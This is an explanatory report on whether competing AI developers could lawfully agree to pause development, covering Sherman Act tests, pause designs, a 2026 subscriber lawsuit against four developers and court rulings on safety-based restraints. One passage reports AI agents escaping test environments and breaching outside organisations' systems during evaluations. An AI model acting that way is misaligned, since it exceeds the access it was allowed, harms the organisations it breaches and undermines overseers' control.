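# Who Could Sue AI Developers That Jointly Pause Development, and What They Could Win

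## What a joint pause is and who can take it to court

A joint pause is an agreement between competing developers of artificial intelligence to stop or slow the training or release of new models. The usual reason is safety, because models gain abilities faster than researchers learn to test and control them, and a pause would give researchers time to catch up. Advocates want the pause to be joint because a developer that stops alone would mostly just lose its lead to a competitor. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

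Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, expects each rival to decide for itself how much to make, how good to make it and when to sell it, because buyers normally do better that way. When rivals agree to hold back, buyers tend to pay more or get worse products, and a joint pause is on its face an agreement to hold back. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) called the conflict between competition law and cooperation on AI significant and little explored. In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, the companies behind Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, over an alleged pact to slow down, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. No court has yet ruled on a joint pause, so this section starts with the general law.

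### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest of the main US antitrust statutes, outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade between the states or with other countries. A plaintiff has to prove that separate parties agreed and that their agreement restrained trade unreasonably. The word "unreasonably" is not in the statute, but the Supreme Court long ago limited Section 1 to unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, explains in its guide to the statutes. Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw an ordinary business partnership, since two partners who pool their work stop competing with each other.

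An agreement needs no signature. Felstead (2025), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk whose *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* is the fullest legal treatment of the subject, cites a Justice Department manual on the point: an understanding or meeting of minds between two competitors is enough, and the agreement itself is the crime. Prosecutors need not show that anyone acted on it. This has an odd consequence for a pause. Suppose that developers agreed in spring to stop training in autumn and then thought better of it. If a court put their pact in the class of agreements that are illegal in themselves, they would have committed the offence in spring. (A private plaintiff would still need a loss to sue over.)

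Independent decisions fall outside Section 1, even when they look alike. If one developer shelves a model because it did badly in safety tests, and a rival reads the news and shelves a similar one, they have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that relied on such parallel conduct by telephone companies. Since then, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an actual agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers do not object to each company slowing its own work, only to the companies agreeing to do so.

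OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of its founding commitments, shows how little can separate a company's own decision to stop competing from an agreement with a rival. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first (roughly, a system that matches people across most valuable work), it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead treats a bare promise to stop competing as a decision that OpenAI makes alone. But the rival would have to accept OpenAI's assistance, and the charter mentions "case-by-case agreements". Felstead argues that if OpenAI signed one, a plaintiff might describe it as an agreement between two competitors that one of them will leave the market. He adds that the charter sets no test for which project would qualify, so the clause may never apply.

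### How courts decide what is unreasonable

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which examines the particular agreement in its market. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition, which takes economists, internal documents and usually a long dispute over how to define the market. Most plaintiffs fail at this step. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show that the agreement also benefits competition, for instance by making possible a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If that argument fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

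Some kinds of agreement are almost always harmful, so courts skip all this and condemn them by category, under what lawyers call the per se rule. The rule covers price fixing, bid rigging (rivals settling in advance who will win a contract) and the division of markets. It ordinarily also covers output restrictions, which are agreements between competitors to supply less than each would alone, because rivals who cut supply together can raise the price without ever discussing it. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendants made an agreement of the forbidden kind, and the defendants may not argue that theirs was a good one. Felstead quotes a federal appeals court that called this the rule's "virtue/vice", because it spares judges a burdensome inquiry by ignoring the effects and justifications in the case before them. If AI developers were tried under this rule, even strong evidence that a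 model was dangerous would not count on the question of liability.

A shortened review, the "quick look", falls between the two. It is for agreements that fit none of the classic categories but whose harm would be obvious to anyone with, in the Supreme Court's words, "even a rudimentary understanding of economics". The court presumes harm, which spares the plaintiff the expense of proving it first, and then considers the defendants' reasons for the agreement. Judges use the quick look sparingly. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on what colleges may offer their athletes, the Supreme Court (2021) acknowledged it but applied the ordinary rule of reason.

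In practice, the choice between these tests determines whether anyone could go to prison. Every violation of Section 1 is technically a felony, but the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, an archived part of its manual for federal prosecutors, reserves criminal cases for per se or "naked" restraints among competitors. A naked restraint is one that serves no larger joint project. The FTC likewise says prosecutions usually concern intentional and clear violations. Executives would face little risk of criminal charges if their pause clearly belonged under the rule of reason, but they would have to take that risk seriously if the pause looked like an output restriction. *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals* lists maximum penalties of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual and a $100 million fine for a company. Another provision lets a court raise the fine to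 as much as twice the gain or twice the loss from the offence.

The choice of test also affects the cost of a defence, though less neatly. The per se rule makes a case cheap to bring and hard to defend, which pushes defendants towards settling. The rule of reason gives them a real chance of winning, but only after years of document production and expert testimony. Developers cannot plan around whichever test suits them, because the judge picks it, sometimes well into the case. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, therefore says a developer's chief lawyer must ask whether the company wants to spend years in litigation, facing several kinds of plaintiff and tripled damages, over an agreement that might prove lawful. He thinks this prospect deters cooperation however the courts would eventually rule, and it is hard to disagree.

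Lawyers dispute whether a joint pause counts as an output restriction. Felstead thinks it does in form, since the parties promise to stop developing and releasing products. He also sees some room for leniency, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, and because courts hesitate to categorically condemn a kind of arrangement they have never seen. The antitrust specialists who gave anonymous answers for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also disagreed. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, while another doubted that judges may weigh safety benefits against lost competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 *Professional Engineers* ruling. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for collective safety work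 than the debate suggests, though such work includes much more than pauses.

### Four designs for a pause

The developers' legal exposure depends on what they promise one another. The most developed proposal is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, evaluators test frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. The other developers are notified and stop their own work on similar models. An investigation follows, the developer puts precautions in place, and everyone resumes only after reaching set safety thresholds. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to get developers to comply, and Felstead (2025) grades the antitrust risk of each.

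In voluntary pausing, developers make no promises but pause because the public would think badly of them if they did not. Felstead sees little legal risk here, since there is no Section 1 case without an express or implied agreement. But voluntary pausing may achieve little. He recounts that Anthropic has said a developer pausing alone would change who leads the race without creating the wider deliberation that a pause is for.

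A pausing agreement is a contract in which developers commit to hire an outside party to run the tests, to tell the other signatories when a model fails, and to stop specified work until it is safe to continue. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) calls the antitrust risk considerable because competitors who sign such a contract explicitly agree to limit research, development and supply. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not help much. It guarantees qualifying joint research ventures the rule of reason, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements that restrict output.

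The shared auditor is meant as a middle way. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests everybody's models. A developer pauses if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a competitor's has. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement but still risky, because one company's failed test suppresses another company's output. Courts may also find a single agreement among rivals that have no contracts with each other, if each signs with a common partner on the understanding that the others will too. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

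Felstead suggests that an independent auditor applying objective tests, with no room for discretion, could support an argument for the rule of reason. The argument is modeled on sport. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a dispute over television rights to college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to an output limit because a league cannot offer games unless its members agree on some restraints. The analogy is weaker for AI because developers already sell their models without a pact to pause. They would have to argue that safe models are a different product that the market cannot supply while developers are racing, which is close to arguing that competition itself is the problem.

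Under the remaining design, a law or regulation requires the pause. A developer that stops because a statute tells it to has not conspired with anyone, and Felstead considers this version free of antitrust risk, but it needs a legislature to act. Developers have meanwhile asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, a request that the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

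Among the three designs that need no new law, a stronger commitment makes the pause more likely to hold but also raises the legal risk. Felstead calls this the real quagmire. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped, with settled rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Each of these requirements would help a plaintiff. The trigger and the conditions for resuming are the terms of the agreement. Notices of failed tests are communications between competitors about unreleased products. Verification leaves a dated record of who stopped, when, and in reliance on whom. Penalties for leaving would be the most damaging evidence, because they show that the laboratories had made promises to each other.

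Each member of a price-fixing cartel can also profit by quietly undercutting the others, so cartels that last usually have some way to monitor members and punish cheats, and investigators look for such arrangements. A carefully built pause would have similar arrangements, whatever its purpose. Developers could leave less evidence of an agreement by dropping the penalties or keeping the terms vague, but each would then expect the others to break the pause.

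### Who can sue

In the United States, several kinds of plaintiff can challenge the same agreement, and none of them can waive the others' claims. The Justice Department and the FTC both bring civil cases, and the FTC says they consult before opening an investigation to avoid duplicating work. Only the Justice Department can seek criminal penalties. The FTC works mainly through Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, a handbook chapter on the agency's powers, describes the act as purely civil and says private parties cannot sue under it.

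State attorneys general can sue in federal court under the Sherman Act on behalf of their residents (a *parens patriae* suit), or they can sue under their own state's antitrust statute. According to *Antitrust Division Relationships with State Attorneys General*, state statutes generally offer tripled damages, civil penalties, injunctions, legal fees, and the power to demand documents and testimony during an investigation. States can sue AI developers even if the federal government decides not to.

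Private parties bring most American antitrust cases because a successful plaintiff collects treble damages, which are three times the proved loss, plus attorneys' fees. The FTC explains that Congress provided for these awards to make costly litigation worthwhile for private parties. In return, courts screen private plaintiffs. They must show antitrust injury, a harm that flows from the loss of competition itself, and antitrust standing, which means being a suitable person to sue among all those the agreement hurt. Customers could make a fairly simple argument that they paid for a service that would have improved faster or cost less if its makers had kept competing.

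Companies outside the pact would need a different argument, because a rival that keeps working while the others pause may well gain from the pause. Such a company could be hurt by being shut out of something. Madhavi Singh made this argument in 2026 about Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies to which Anthropic gave exclusive access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, for finding and fixing security flaws. The consortium included CrowdStrike but left out smaller cybersecurity firms that compete with it. Singh warned that a court might see this as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies jointly deny outsiders something they need to compete, and that such a refusal can be illegal per se. If developers paused public release but kept sharing their strongest models among themselves or with chosen partners, the firms left outside could make the same complaint.

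Foreign authorities can act on an agreement that affects their own markets. The European Union and the United Kingdom both ban anticompetitive agreements, and neither requires the authority to prove the effects of a "by-object restriction", an agreement so harmful by nature that its effects need no proof. The table below organises plaintiffs by forum and remedy, as Collins (2022) does for American plaintiffs in *Antitrust Law*, a set of Georgetown University teaching materials, and adds the European and British authorities.

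| Plaintiff | Law used | What it can win |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Sherman Act, Section 1, in a criminal or civil case | Fines and prison terms in a criminal case; injunctions, and damages for the US government's own losses, in a civil one |
| Federal Trade Commission | Section 5 of the FTC Act, civil only | An order to stop, with civil penalties for disobeying it |
| State attorneys general | Sherman Act on behalf of residents; state antitrust statutes | Treble damages and injunctions; also civil penalties under many state statutes |
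| Customers, such as subscribers | Sherman Act, through the right to sue in the Clayton Act of 1914; state statutes | Treble damages, legal fees and injunctions |
| Excluded firms | The same statutes, usually alleging a concerted refusal to deal | Treble damages on their own lost business, legal fees and injunctions |
| European Commission; UK Competition and Markets Authority | Article 101 of the EU treaty; Chapter I of the UK Competition Act 1998 | Fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover; orders to end the agreement |

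## The 2026 slowdown statements and the subscribers' lawsuit

The four subscribers who sued in September 2026 based their case on public statements by company leaders, and the order of those statements matters. By June, the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Near the end, Anthropic wrote that if there were a way to verify what other developers were doing, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", so long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. On 29 June, Felstead wrote that this meant a market leader was publicly prepared to stop developing its most lucrative products if its competitors also stopped.

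The offer was not binding. Anthropic said only what it expected to do under a condition that nobody could yet meet. It did say it would spend the coming months talking to policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies about "how to create better options for coordination".

In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a joint statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani reports that they also called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out largely by AI systems. The subscribers say that the signatories included executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that company representatives have met regularly in a working group since July. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not mentioned in connection with the statement or the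 working group.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had long tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, but that he had become convinced over the previous few months that this was not enough. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he concluded, adding that progress would still seem fast. Vonk (2026) noted the same day, in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, that only one of the plan's three steps was a commitment. Anthropic would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company. The rest of the plan consisted of requests to the industry. Amodei also anticipated the legal difficulty, writing that the government should mediate talks between laboratories or at least enable them, and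 that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The replies came within hours. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, Levine (2026) sets out the sequence that the subscribers allege. Musk reposted the proposal after about an hour with the words "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Amodei about the need to "pace the frontier", and promised that his company would take the plan's first step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed in July. On 14 September Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that the company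 had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers filed their complaint on 18 September.

### The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*

*Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* is case number 3:26-cv-10693 in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they hope to represent paying subscribers to the four companies' services nationwide. They represent only themselves until a judge certifies that class by finding the members' claims alike enough to try together. They bring a single claim, under Section 1, and want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

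The plaintiffs say that the defendants did everything in the open. They rely on ordinary contract law, alleging that Amodei made an offer and the other three accepted it. Price-fixing plaintiffs usually allege secret meetings and then spend years looking for evidence of them. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in this complaint, and every factual source is a press report or a named executive's public statement. The plaintiffs will therefore have little trouble proving what was said, but it will be harder to show that the words amounted to a promise.

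The plaintiffs argue that a subscription buys a company's most capable models and its continuing improvements. If the companies agree to improve more slowly, customers pay the same monthly price for a worse product than competition would have delivered, which the plaintiffs call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes their argument that consumers are hurt when the main rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce." They concede that no effect has reached the products yet, since they date the agreement to September and development takes months. But they argue that the agreement has already changed what each company has reason to invest in and release, and that a court should stop it now.

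The subscribers do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove bad faith, and they can use the companies' own warnings to argue that a handful of firms should not settle such a dangerous matter among themselves. But this approach makes an agreement harder to prove, because the plaintiffs have in effect conceded that the companies had an honest reason to slow down, and a company with such a reason may well have decided to do so on its own.

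The exchange about a waiver is central to the complaint. The plaintiffs point out that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to do anything. They then plead Amodei's request as proof that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. The request is weaker evidence than it looks, because a careful company that thinks something may be illegal without a waiver asks for one before acting. Taken alone, the request fits a company that was holding back at least as well as one that had already made a deal. Lehane's remark is better evidence for the plaintiffs, because it indicates that the three companies had been in talks for weeks before Amodei asked.

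Altman's full sentence also does not have to refer to a slowdown. He welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements and said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". A company can provide confidence about safety by letting inspectors in, without slowing development. A civil plaintiff under Section 1 does not have to prove that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, so the waiver evidence matters mainly for what it suggests about whether they had an agreement at all.

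### How courts tell an agreement from imitation

Rivals may lawfully copy each other. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a dispute between cigarette makers over below-cost pricing, the Supreme Court described how a few large sellers can keep prices high because each watches the others and recognises their shared interest. The Court called this tacit collusion and said it is "not in itself unlawful". There seems to be little reason for judges to treat copying a rival's pauses more harshly than copying its prices.

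Watching competitors works less well for a pause than for prices. A petrol station can read a competitor's price off its sign, but nobody outside a laboratory can see a training run. A developer that wants to know whether the others have really stopped has to go beyond watching and ask them or send in an inspector.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is the plaintiffs' most useful precedent. The manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they make later-run cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket and stop showing their films in double features. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the demand with one another, but the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same letter,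 and each stood to lose business by complying alone and to gain if everybody complied. The new terms also broke sharply with past practice. The Court held that it was enough that the distributors knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

The Court required more in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), where a herbicide distributor claimed that Monsanto had cut it off because other distributors complained about its low prices. The Court held that a termination following complaints does not prove an agreement, because the manufacturer may have had its own reasons. A plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action. Spray-Rite still won, because Monsanto had pressed other price-cutters to charge its suggested prices and one had told the company that it would. In a footnote, the Court explained that a distributor does not enter an agreement merely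 by following a suggested price. The manufacturer must have sought the distributor's assent, and the distributor must have communicated it.

*Monsanto* governs what a plaintiff must prove by trial. *Twombly*, the telephone case, requires a complaint to contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible. The customers in *Twombly* relied partly on a public remark, as the subscribers do. The head of one telephone company had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court read the full newspaper article and was not persuaded, because the companies had obvious reasons of their own to stay out of each other's territories. It also noted that the customers had named no specific time, place or person involved in the alleged agreement.

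Appeals from the Northern District of California go to the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings on parallel conduct mostly favour defendants at this stage. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), it expected the complaint to state who did what, with whom, where and when. The court also looks for "plus factors", extra facts that are hard to explain unless the firms had coordinated. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), it upheld the dismissal of a suit by guitar buyers. Several manufacturers had adopted similar advertising-price policies under pressure from the same large retailer and had attended the same trade meetings, but each had its own reason to please an important customer.

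The case most like a slowdown is a 2022 ruling on memory chips, because it concerned supply. Buyers accused Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, which together make nearly all the world's DRAM chips, of agreeing to hold back production. Their evidence included executives' public statements about supply. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because each firm could sensibly have followed the others without a deal. Other courts have been more receptive. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers proceed with a lawsuit against four airlines whose executives had talked publicly of "capacity discipline", and two of the airlines later settled.

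Older Ninth Circuit rulings help the subscribers. In *Petroleum Products* (1990), the court let several states pursue oil companies that had publicly announced price changes to their dealers, because a jury could find that the announcements served little purpose except to help the companies coordinate. In *Esco v. United States* (1965), the court described a hypothetical meeting of five competitors. One says he will not fix prices with anybody but will charge a certain amount, and then leaves. Another says he does not care what the rest do, but he will charge the same. A third names the same price, and the other two say nothing. If all five then charge that price, the court wrote, a jury may, but need not, find a conspiracy.

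### The September statements as evidence

The subscribers can answer *Kendall*'s questions better than most plaintiffs because they have names, dates and, for one reply, the approximate hour. Like the cinema manager, Amodei addressed every major competitor at once, and each knew that the others had read the same proposal. The July statement shows a motive, because its signatories said that competition kept them from slowing alone. The sequence also seems to fit the *Monsanto* footnote, since Amodei sought his rivals' assent and they publicly communicated it the same day. Vague terms do not defeat the claim either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a case about oil companies that bought surplus petrol to prop up its price, the Supreme Court held that competitors can fix prices without agreeing on an exact figure.

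The defendants' best answer is that "agree" can mean sharing an opinion rather than making a promise. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei that the frontier needs pacing, which on its face is an opinion. He committed OpenAI only to the first step of the plan, outside evaluators, and letting them in does not cut a company's output. Musk promised nothing in his three words. None of the four men said how much slower development should go, from what date, for which models or by what measure. Without a baseline, it is hard to say what a company would have to do to break the alleged agreement. That gap is more serious than a missing price in a price-fixing case, where everybody at least knows that prices are meant to rise.

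The defendants can also point out that no slowdown has happened yet. In *Interstate Circuit*, the distributors had changed their contracts, and the Court inferred an agreement from that conduct. In the memory-chip case, even parallel conduct was not enough. The subscribers can show that rivals openly endorsed the same proposal, but they can't show that any of them slowed down. An agreement can violate Section 1 before anyone carries it out, but the subscribers would then have to prove the agreement from the statements alone.

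Each company also had its own reasons to worry. By late September, AI models had broken out of tests several times, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Claude models had got into three organisations' live systems during evaluations, and Gemini had breached three companies using guessed passwords and exposed credentials. Four executives who read such news might well reach the same conclusion separately, as the guitar makers did under pressure from the same retailer.

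On 26 September, eight days after the subscribers sued, Fortune reported in a headline that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A plaintiff could argue that this was the start of the slowdown, but the more natural explanation is that OpenAI stopped to deal with a safety problem, which it may do on its own. If every pause has a plausible cause specific to one company, plaintiffs will struggle to use pauses as evidence of an agreement.

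On the public statements alone, the subscribers seem to have strong evidence of who took part in an agreement and when, but weak evidence of what was agreed. The evidence best supports an agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to keep talking about safety, and perhaps to accept outside evaluators. An agreement to slow down is possible, but a court would have to infer it. The case against SpaceXAI is the weakest, because Musk's post is nearly all that connects it to the others, and Lehane's account of several weeks' joint work covers only the other three. A judge could reasonably dismiss the claim against SpaceXAI and let the rest proceed, or dismiss everything and allow the plaintiffs to try again with more facts.

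### The case in early December 2026

The plaintiffs had served all four defendants by 3 October. Levine gives 14 October as the deadline for OpenAI's response and 15 October for the others, with a first case conference before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins on 23 December. A magistrate judge can decide a civil case only if all the parties consent, so the case may still move to a district judge. No outlet appears to have reported a ruling, a motion to dismiss or a similar suit by early December, but routine filings seldom make the news, and a motion to dismiss is the expected response.

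If the defendants move to dismiss, the judge will assume that the facts in the complaint are true, but not the plaintiffs' characterisation of them. She may read all of Amodei's essay, not only the sentences the plaintiffs chose, as the Supreme Court read the whole article in *Twombly*. Surviving the motion would give the plaintiffs discovery, the power to demand documents and question executives under oath, but would not establish that the companies agreed to anything. The working group's emails and minutes, which the plaintiffs could then obtain, would probably settle that question far better than the posts can. If the judge dismissed the case for lack of an agreement, she would not decide whether a real joint pause is legal.

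Meanwhile, the public argument has moved towards legislation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for an AI law and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. The principles, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses one by one, include pacing, risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This is closer to what the subscribers accept, since they say they do not object to companies asking Congress for rules or slowing down on their own.

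The change of emphasis would not erase any agreement made in September. To leave a conspiracy, a member ordinarily has to do something that plainly contradicts its aim and make that known to the other members. But the November essay may matter to the injunction, because the plaintiffs must show a threat of future harm to get one. If each company is now pursuing its own measures and asking Congress for the rest, the defendants can argue that there is no joint conduct left for a judge to stop.

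## Court rulings on rivals who restrained trade in the name of safety

If the subscribers prove an agreement, or developers sign a contract to pause, the companies would say they acted for safety. Engineers, dentists, doctors and lawyers have defended their own agreements similarly and have nearly always lost. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

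### The engineers' ban on bidding

In 1964 the Society adopted an ethics rule against competitive bidding. A member could not give a client a price, or any figure that would let the client compare prices, until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted, the member had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972. The Society answered that engineers who compete on price would be tempted to do inferior work, which would endanger the public.

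The trial judge made no finding on whether price competition had led to dangerous engineering, and the Supreme Court held that none was needed. The Court was willing to assume that competition sometimes leads suppliers to sell defective products, but under the rule of reason, judges ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good. The Court called the Society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

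Because the per se rule shuts out safety arguments, AI developers' lawyers would work hard to get the case judged under the rule of reason. Felstead warns that even if they succeed, the court might still refuse to count safety as a benefit.

The Supreme Court also rejected an exception for dangerous products, saying it would amount to repealing the statute, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if made badly. An industry that thinks competition does not suit it should ask for an exemption from Congress, which has excused farm cooperatives and insurers, among others, from parts of the law. The engineers pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by much the same method as theirs. The Court replied that one buyer's decision to ignore price does not entitle sellers to impose that choice on every other buyer. By the same reasoning,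 a government's preference for slower AI development would not authorise developers to agree to slow down.

The Court then upheld an order that barred the Society from adopting any official opinion or guideline "stating or implying that competitive bidding is unethical". Only Chief Justice Burger agreed with the Society that this violated its freedom of speech. AI developers have presented much of their case for slowing down through public statements, some of them joint. A court that found a pause unlawful could probably bar the developers from issuing more joint statements that fast development is irresponsible, though they could still lobby the government together.

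Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist accepted the result because the ban was far too broad, but they did not rule out counting benefits other than competition in some cases. Blackmun gave the example of a medical association that sets minimum standards of competence, which may reduce the number of doctors. His opinion comes closest in the case to accepting safety as a justification, and later rulings have done little to expand that possibility.

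### Dentists, lawyers, athletes and doctors

In the 1970s, dental insurers in Indiana asked for patients' x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. Fewer than 100 dentists formed a federation whose "work rule" forbade members to submit x-rays with claims. The federation said that insurers who judged from x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. In *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a unanimous Supreme Court applied the rule of reason and ruled against the dentists. It held that they had jointly withheld a service and were not entitled to decide that their customers "do not need that which they demand". A plaintiff would quote that line against a joint pause, since AI subscribers demand better models. The Court also held that the FTC did not have to prove anyone had paid more.

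The dentists had poor evidence. They could not name a patient whom the insurers' reviews had harmed, and one of the federation's founders had earlier told colleagues that "the name of the game is money". AI developers could bring much better evidence of danger, including their own models' escapes from tests. But the Court called the dentists' argument flawed in law as well as in fact, so the same argument could fail even with better evidence.

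The most sympathetic defendants were about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who made their living defending poor people in criminal cases for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 about 90 per cent of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. Within ten days officials thought the criminal courts were near collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. An administrative judge at the FTC would have dismissed the case because he saw "no harm done", but the commissioners held the boycott illegal per se.

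In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused new cases defending the poor until the city raised their pay. The Court assumed that the old rates were unreasonably low, that higher pay had improved the defence of the poor, and that the city would not have raised the rates without a boycott. It still ruled against the lawyers because it said its task did not include judging the "social utility or political wisdom of price-fixing agreements".

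The lawyers also argued that they had only been trying to get a law passed. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, named for a 1961 case about railroads lobbying against truckers, competitors may campaign together for legislation, even if it would hurt their rivals. But the lawyers had used the restraint itself to press for the law, and it would have done the same damage if no law had followed. AI developers may therefore ask Congress together for a mandatory pause, but they may not jointly pause beforehand to pressure Congress.

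Developers could argue that their motive was different. The Court stressed that the lawyers' immediate aim was higher pay, whereas developers would say that theirs was to prevent a disaster. The distinction has some force, but the Court also approved the view that restricting supply is the essence of price fixing, whether sellers agree on a price or on an output. A pause would also have some financial benefits for developers, who would save the cost of training runs while still collecting subscriptions.

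*NCAA v. Alston*, the 2021 case about college athletes, suggests that the engineers' ruling still holds. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) asked for lenient treatment because its limits on what athletes could receive served education and amateur sport. All nine justices refused, citing the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases, and like those rulings, they directed requests for special treatment to Congress. The NCAA had more success arguing about what customers want than about the worth of its mission. The trial judge found that some fans value college sport partly because the players are not salaried professionals, and she let the NCAA keep limiting pay unrelated to education, which the athletes did not challenge in the Supreme Court. She struck down its limits on education-related benefits such as paid internships.

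One appeals court has let defendants justify a restraint on grounds close to safety. In 1966 the American Medical Association (AMA) labelled chiropractic an "unscientific cult", and it treated doctors' referrals to chiropractors as unethical. Four chiropractors sued in 1976. The AMA won the first trial, but the Seventh Circuit ordered another because the jury had considered more than the effect on competition. For the second trial, the court allowed a "patient care defence", which required the AMA to show that its concern for scientific method was genuine and objectively reasonable, that this concern was its dominant motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have met it.

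The AMA met the requirements on sincerity and motive but not the others. Its own committee had seen evidence that chiropractors treated some back injuries better than doctors did, and the AMA offered no proof that a milder measure, such as public education, would have failed. The Seventh Circuit affirmed the judgment against it in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), 14 years after the chiropractors sued.

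AI developers could probably show a genuine and reasonable concern, but proving that no less restrictive measure would be enough looks much harder. Plaintiffs would suggest outside evaluators, published test results or separate slowdowns by each company, all of which leave the companies competing. The developers would answer that any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, which repeats the engineers' complaint about competition. The defence may also be obsolete. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that later Supreme Court decisions might cast doubt on it, but did not have to decide because the AMA had failed to prove the defence. The Seventh Circuit's view does not bind the California court that has the subscribers' case.

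### Safety standards and sports leagues

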